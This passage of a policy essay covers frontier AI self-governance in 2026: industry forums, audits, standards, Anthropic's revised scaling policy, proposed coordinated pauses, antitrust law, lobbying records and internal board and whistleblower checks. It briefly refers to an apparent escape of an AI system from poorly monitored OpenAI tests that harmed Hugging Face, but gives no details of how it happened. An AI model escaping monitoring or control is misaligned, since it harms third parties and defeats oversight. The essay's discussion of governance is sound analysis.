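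Steam boilers also show why a good standard may not be enough. The Franklin Institute, a private scientific body in Philadelphia, proposed safety rules for them in 1836 after a series of deadly explosions on riverboats. Congress passed a weak law two years later, but boiler explosions kept killing passengers. Congress did not require strict testing and inspection until 1852.

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded an industry body for frontier AI, the Frontier Model Forum, in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. The Forum publishes best practices, and in March 2025 it announced an agreement for members to share information about threats and weaknesses in their models. Ball thinks a neutral go-between is valuable because rivals that share information directly risk an antitrust investigation and may not trust a regulator with their secrets. But the Forum doesn't inspect or punish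 its members, so it does much less than INPO does for nuclear plants.

Evaluators have started to set standards for themselves. METR, Transluce and six other organisations founded the AI Evaluator Forum in December 2025. Its first standard requires evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest and bars payment that depends on the result. The standard could make audits easier to compare, but a company can still hire an evaluator that ignores it.

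Private standards gain much more force when a law refers to them. American makers of aircraft software can satisfy the Federal Aviation Administration by following a standard from RTCA, a private association. The EU's AI Act similarly presumes that a company complies if it follows an approved European standard. The European bodies began work on those standards in May 2023 and expected to finish in 2026, and about three years is a very long time in AI development. In California, SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they use standards and best practices, so they would at least have to explain what they had done about a detailed new standard.

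### What still needs a statute

Companies can set up weaker versions of most of these arrangements by contract. The table compares them with the versions that need a law.

| Design | What companies can do without a new law | What needs a statute |
|---|---|---|
| Audits | Hire an auditor and publish the findings | Make an unwilling company accept an audit |
| Assigned auditors | Pay into a common fund and let an outsider assign auditors | Stop a company from leaving after a bad report |
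| Auditor of auditors | Pay for public ratings of auditors | Ban a bad auditor |
| Regulatory markets | Buy a private certificate | License private regulators and make companies use them |
| Legal protection for certified developers | Very little | Limit injured people's right to sue |
| Insurance | Buy cover and accept the insurer's conditions | Make cover compulsory |
| Standards | Write and follow them | Penalise companies that ignore them |

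States can pass many of these laws, and Illinois already requires annual audits, but Congress could preempt state laws. Customers can also push for audits without a new law. Brundage and colleagues suggest that governments require audits from the AI companies they buy from, and a bank or hospital could do the same. These demands would have less effect on a company that sells mainly to the public or keeps its most powerful model for internal use.

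None of the voluntary arrangements lets an outsider stop a release without the company's continued consent. A level 3 auditor who discovered a serious danger could warn the board and refuse to approve the company's safety claims, but the company could still release the model. The company could give its auditor a veto by contract, but it could later end the contract if the veto hurt its business. The suspension power in the FRONTIER Act would not depend on the company's consent.

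## What should AI companies do while there is no federal law?

Besides stopping dangerous releases, a regulator sets the same rules for every company, makes companies hand over information, checks that the information is true and punishes those that break the rules, including companies that never agreed to them. It can also make rivals slow down together, and it answers to officials whom voters can remove. Without a federal regulator, companies, private bodies and states can do parts of these jobs.

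| Job | Company policy | Joint commitments | Private bodies | State law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set common rules | No: each company writes its own | Partly: signatories share broad duties but choose the details | Partly: companies can ignore a private standard | Partly: the duties are common, but each company writes its own framework |
| Compel information | No: a company chooses what to publish | No: nobody can force a signatory to disclose | Partly: an auditor or insurer can demand records, but only under a contract | Partly: developers must publish plans, but few incidents are reportable |
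| Verify | Partly: a company can let evaluators in, and can also remove them | Partly: the White House Accord promises audits, but nobody has to publish them | Partly: auditors see what the company lets them see | Partly: only Illinois requires audits, starting in 2028 |
| Punish | Partly: a company can discipline staff but won't fine itself | No: the joint commitments have no penalties | Partly: an insurer can charge more, and a certifier can withdraw approval | Partly: states can fine companies, but the sums are small |
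| Cover companies that never signed up | No: a policy binds one company at most | No: outsiders owe nothing | No: a company can turn down an auditor | Yes: a law needs nobody's consent, though foreign developers may be hard to sue |
| Coordinate a slowdown | No: rivals can carry on | Partly: rivals could agree, at some risk under antitrust law | Partly: an auditor could check that everyone had slowed but couldn't order it | No: the three frontier laws don't limit the pace of development |
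| Answer to the public | No: managers answer to owners | No: voters can't amend or enforce a promise | No: auditors and insurers answer to clients and owners | Partly: voters choose the officials, but only in their own state |

State law works best because it applies without a company's consent, but it doesn't coordinate a slowdown. A company that wants to be careful still has to decide how much to hold back when its rivals may not.

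### Keep firm limits whatever rivals do

Anthropic published the first safety framework of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The company implied that it would stop training or releasing models if its safeguards fell behind the models' abilities. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI.

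A company that has promised to stop has a strong reason to get its safeguards ready in time. Anthropic (2026) credits its policy with pushing it to build better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, which it switched on in May 2025. Williams and Freund add that a company that actually paused would credibly signal that the danger was serious, which might move governments or rivals to act.

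The main argument against one company pausing alone now comes from Anthropic itself, which reportedly believes that such a pause would change who leads the field without creating the wider deliberation needed (Quartz, 2026). Firm limits can also discourage honesty, because a company that must stop for a year if it crosses a threshold has a strong reason to decide that it hasn't crossed it.

Evidence about a model's risk is often unclear. Anthropic found that its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, nor could it use those tests to show that the risk was high. It supported a longer laboratory trial, but more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

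Some of the old limits may also have been impossible for one company to meet. Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

These replies are more convincing against an open-ended promise to stop than against less demanding limits. A company can monitor its own tests and filter dangerous requests without falling far behind its rivals, so it should do both whatever they do. Anthropic still promises to keep its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons regardless of what other companies do.

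### Make limits depend on rivals

Anthropic rewrote the policy on 24 February 2026. One reason it gave was federal politics. It said that government action on AI safety had been slow and that policymakers now put competitiveness and economic growth first. It had hoped that governments would help with the hardest safeguards by the time its models needed them, but it faced what it called "an anti-regulatory political climate".

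Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, separates what the company will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It also includes three promises that depend on competitors.

| Situation | Anthropic's promise |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or soon will, and clear evidence shows that no competitor is close | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
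| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk | Match or exceed their safeguards, and delay if necessary |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

Neither of Anthropic's promises to delay covers a close race in which one competitor has weak safeguards, which is probably the most likely case. Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other situations. Even when Anthropic leads, the delay can last only as long as the lead does. *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026), an anonymous critique on the forum LessWrong, predicts that the lead will be less than a month.

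The definition of "highly capable" is also hard to meet. A model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or if research by AI probably doubles the pace of progress. In Anthropic's example, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each normally triple in a year, for a combined 9-fold gain, so doubling the pace would mean an 81-fold gain (9 × 9) in one year. In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that a model wouldn't meet the second test if AI greatly sped up research but other obstacles kept overall progress steady.

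In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, treats the revision as a matter of trust because Anthropic abandoned commitments, including one not to go ahead when doing so would be dangerous. But that promise had always been weaker than it sounded. The 2023 policy had an exception for an "extreme emergency", and the second version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to cross a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund criticise Anthropic for leaving people with the impression that the promise was binding.

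They came to view the revision more favourably because they think admitting a constraint is better than retaining a promise that nobody will honour. Anthropic also now publishes a risk report every three to six months that covers some models it uses only internally and explains why it decided to go ahead. But the company largely judges its own progress, and other companies might copy the retreat without publishing similar reports.

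The effect of a conditional promise also depends heavily on where each company starts. If two companies promise to match each other's safeguards and both start with strong ones, both have a reason to keep them. If both start with weak safeguards, each can wait for the other to improve, and they can keep their promises indefinitely without making anything safer. Some company has to improve first, and conditional promises give none of them a reason to do so. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic used to start from strong future safeguards and let itself weaken them, whereas it now starts from weaker ones and offers to strengthen them.

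### Agree to slow down together

If all the leading companies slowed at once, none would have to fall behind. On 4 June 2026, Anthropic proposed that the top companies find a coordinated way to pause, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). OpenAI had argued for a different approach the day before. In late July, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", Fortune (2026) reported. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing automated AI development, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

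Amodei went further on 12 September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed three steps:

1. Each company lets in embedded evaluators, so that others can trust its promises.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, including China.

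He thought the 2023 calls for a pause had made little sense, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones. But he argued that an extra year or two of research now, before models reached critical abilities, could greatly reduce the danger.

Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, endorsed the essay within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Altman also made the same promise about evaluators (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). David Sacks, by then a former White House official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know the plan was either an election stunt or a bid for "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect the companies they are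 supposed to restrain.

In November, Anthropic took two measurable steps on its own. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research to make future models more capable. It also delayed pretraining, the first main stage of training, on its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January (Parekh, 2026, *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*). Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

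The 14-day wait is very short. If Anthropic finished such a model every 120 days, the wait would cover about 12% of the time, compared with 50% to 75% for the proposed legal wait, and researchers could keep using the previous model during it. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), Olle Häggström compares the offer to driving at 85 kilometres an hour instead of 90 in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. The six-week delay is a more serious sacrifice because it holds up the whole next model.

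Amodei accepts that American companies can't slow down by more than their lead over China without falling behind. If that lead is three to five months, an American slowdown alone can't provide the year or two he says would help most. He wants to keep export controls, which might lengthen the lead, and to seek an understanding with China, which would make the lead matter less. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) argues that the risk will stay too high without many years of slowdown. Lifland would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, then try very hard to negotiate with China, and resume slowly only if the talks failed.

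*Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026) dismisses the slowdown plan as a "moat" that protects the leaders. The suspicion is reasonable, since a company that is ahead gains if everyone stops where they are. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) agrees that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous but doubts that the industry should be allowed to police itself, and notes that Anthropic was winning the race at the time. Amodei himself told CBS in November 2025 that he was "deeply uncomfortable" with a few companies making these decisions (Rogelberg, 2025). A public body would be a better judge of how fast everyone should go, but a company that sees a danger today can't wait for that body to be created.

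### What antitrust law permits

Competitors who agree to hold back products risk breaking section 1 of the Sherman Act, which bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts weigh the benefits of most such agreements against the harm to competition, but they treat agreements to limit output as illegal whatever the justification. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warns that a coordinated pause could count as an agreement to limit output.

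He considers a scheme from the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. When a model fails a test for dangerous abilities, its developer stops work on it and tells the other companies, which stop work on similar models until somebody has dealt with the danger. The legal risk depends on how the companies arrange this:

- **Separate decisions.** Each company decides for itself whether to stop. This raises little legal concern, but a rival can carry on.
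- **A shared auditor.** Each company signs its own contract with the same auditor, which runs the tests and triggers the pauses. This is easier to defend, but one company's failed test still holds back another company's product.
- **A formal agreement.** The companies promise one another to stop. This is the most reliable arrangement and the most likely to be illegal.

To make a pause work, companies need clear commitments, notice to one another and penalties for cheating, but these would also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement existed.

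A safety motive might not protect companies that agree to a pause from antitrust liability. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering association's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from dangerous work. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to a pause that prevented a catastrophe, but a company's lawyers would still have to consider the risk of years of litigation and damages of three times the plaintiffs' losses. State attorneys general could sue even if the federal government approved the pause.

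The Justice Department and the FTC have opened a joint inquiry into collaboration between competitors, and Felstead wants the agencies to say when they would weigh the benefits of a pause. New guidance would help, though private plaintiffs could still sue. A statute that required developers to stop at a specified danger level would largely remove the antitrust problem, because companies would be obeying the law rather than conspiring. In the meantime, each company can publish the conditions under which it would stop and let evaluators report whether it did.

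### Press for binding rules

A company that asks for a law can accept a burden without giving its rivals an advantage, because the law would apply to them too. In June 2026, Amodei proposed outside testing of powerful models and government power to block or reverse a release (Ryan, *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, 2026). In July, Hassabis proposed a standards body that the industry would fund and the federal government would oversee, with voluntary reviews that could later become binding (Axios, *AI's manifesto war*, 2026).

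The heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all published similar proposals within five weeks. In the same period, the government twice intervened to restrict or delay access to frontier models (Axios, *Behind the Curtain*, 2026). Companies therefore had a practical reason to prefer written rules, which they can at least plan for.

Sacks mocked Amodei's approach as a "DMV for AI", a reference to the American offices that issue driving licences and are notorious for delays. Fortune (2026) countered that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation. The charge of regulatory capture is weaker against a bill like the FRONTIER Act, which puts the heaviest duties on companies with billions in revenue, than against rules that a start-up couldn't afford to follow.

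Which rule a company supports also matters. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a proposed framework in which CAISI would have to test every frontier model but couldn't block its release. If CAISI missed a deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. A company could support this framework and truthfully say it favoured mandatory government testing.

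Companies' lobbying has only sometimes matched their public statements. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required safety plans for the largest models, but the governor vetoed it. OpenAI opposed the bill. According to the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, Anthropic first opposed it too, then wrote that its benefits "likely outweigh its costs", adding that "we are not certain of this".

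Anthropic's record has since become more consistent. Amodei publicly opposed the ten-year freeze on state laws in 2025 and proposed a federal disclosure standard instead, according to *In 10 years, all bets are off*. The company endorsed California's SB 53 before the governor signed it, and its donation to Public First also fits its public statements.

OpenAI's record is less clear. It supported the 2026 Senate talks more than any other company did, but its president, Greg Brockman, backed the super PAC that opposes strict rules. He donated personally, but a senator who fears that super PAC may not care whether the money came from him or from OpenAI. Meta made the freeze on state laws a top priority, then a year later signed the White House Accord, whose signatories wrote that its steps might eventually become law.

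Federal disclosure forms show which bills a company lobbied on and roughly how much it spent, but not which side it took. A company that wants people to believe its calls for regulation could name the bill it supports, publish the amendments it asks for and stop funding trade groups that work against it.

### Is self-policing enough?

President Trump praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing" when they signed the accord, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was "no conflict between innovation, technology and safety", Duball reported. On this view, developers know their own models best, and customers will avoid products that cause problems. House Speaker Johnson said technology had already "rendered obsolete" the solutions in an earlier House report on AI.

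The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, an unreliable product, supports this view to some extent. But safety and profit don't always coincide. OpenAI failed to monitor tests that were part of preparing products for release, and Hugging Face bore part of the harm from the escape. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, whom Duball quotes, argues that only liability, regulation and a change in the race itself will reduce the risks, because the public bears the consequences of the companies' unsafe decisions.

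Johnson's complaint also applies to company policies, which go out of date quickly. Anthropic published five versions of its policy between February and July 2026.

### Does self-governance delay a law?

Voluntary promises can make a law seem unnecessary, and Vance presented the White House Accord as a reason not to need one. Two weeks earlier, Berkowitz had suggested that the industry might only be able to avoid a crackdown on someone else's terms by putting safety ahead of growth. But we can't blame the accord for the failure of Senator Warner's bill the same day, because someone would almost certainly have objected anyway.

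Later laws have also drawn heavily on voluntary policies. Anthropic says its policy and similar ones helped inform SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU's code of practice for AI developers, and Williams and Freund agree that company frameworks served as a foundation for them. Legislators could require a safety framework fairly easily because several companies had already shown they could write one. The laws also kept a weakness of the voluntary policies, because they mostly let each company choose what to promise in its framework.

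Anthropic weakened its promise to stop partly because the government action it had hoped for did not come. If other companies reason the same way, a long delay in Congress will weaken voluntary safeguards as well as leave them without legal backing.

Voluntary promises are most useful to legislators when companies publish the results, including the failures. For example, Anthropic found that its biology thresholds were ambiguous, which is a good reason for Congress not to base a law on a single test score. Legislators will learn much less from the accord if the companies keep its audits private. Signatories that don't want to delay a law could also say, with each promise, that they support making it compulsory.

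### Boards, owners and whistleblowers

A company can give somebody inside it the power to overrule its chief executive, but OpenAI's history shows how hard that power can be to use. Its nonprofit board dismissed Altman in November 2023, but he was back within five days, after more than 700 of the roughly 770 employees threatened to leave. Three of the four directors who had removed him then left the board. The board had the legal authority to dismiss him, but it had explained its decision poorly and had no support from the staff or investors the company depended on.

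OpenAI reorganised its for-profit arm in October 2025 as a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose. Under an agreement with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, a safety committee of the board can halt a release. The attorneys general could demand this power because existing state law lets them supervise charities; no frontier AI statute provides it. But the committee did not prevent OpenAI from running tests without proper monitoring in 2026.

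Public benefit corporation status offers little protection by itself. Only shareholders can sue to enforce the required balance between profit and public benefit, and a company can drop the status, as xAI quietly did in 2024.

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company, can elect some of its directors. Anthropic said in 2023 that a large enough majority of shareholders could change this arrangement without the trustees' consent. The trustees must approve the choice of outside reviewers for Anthropic's risk reports, and since April 2026 they can also demand a review. If Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by arguing that rivals' models are dangerous too, both the trust and the board must approve the report. But the reports don't accompany every release, so that approval could come after a model is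 in use.

The trust hasn't yet faced a public test like the one OpenAI's board faced in 2023. Anthropic went public in the autumn of 2026, which gave it many more shareholders to satisfy. On the day it announced the six-week training delay, its shares rose about 8% in early trading, according to Parekh. Investors may have had other reasons to buy that day, but they did not obviously punish the company for slowing down. They might react differently to a year-long delay.

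Employees often know about a danger before directors do. OpenAI used to make departing staff sign agreements not to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. It dropped the practice in May 2024 after journalists exposed it. Anthropic promises not to use such agreements to stop anyone from raising safety concerns. In September 2026 one of its researchers, Jacob Coxon, resigned and said publicly that people building AI believed it could "kill us all by the end of the decade", as Trent recounts. A senior colleague publicly agreed with him. Amodei's call for a slowdown followed within days, although he gave faster progress and the attack on Hugging Face as his reasons.

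Anthropic's staff can report a breach of its safety policy anonymously and choose a recipient who doesn't answer to the officer in charge of the policy. The board receives a summary every quarter and must hear promptly about any confirmed breach that creates a serious safety risk. The two OpenAI employees who warned about poor monitoring took their concerns to executives who had a release schedule to protect. Independent directors who received a similar complaint directly could still do nothing, but they would share responsibility for the result.
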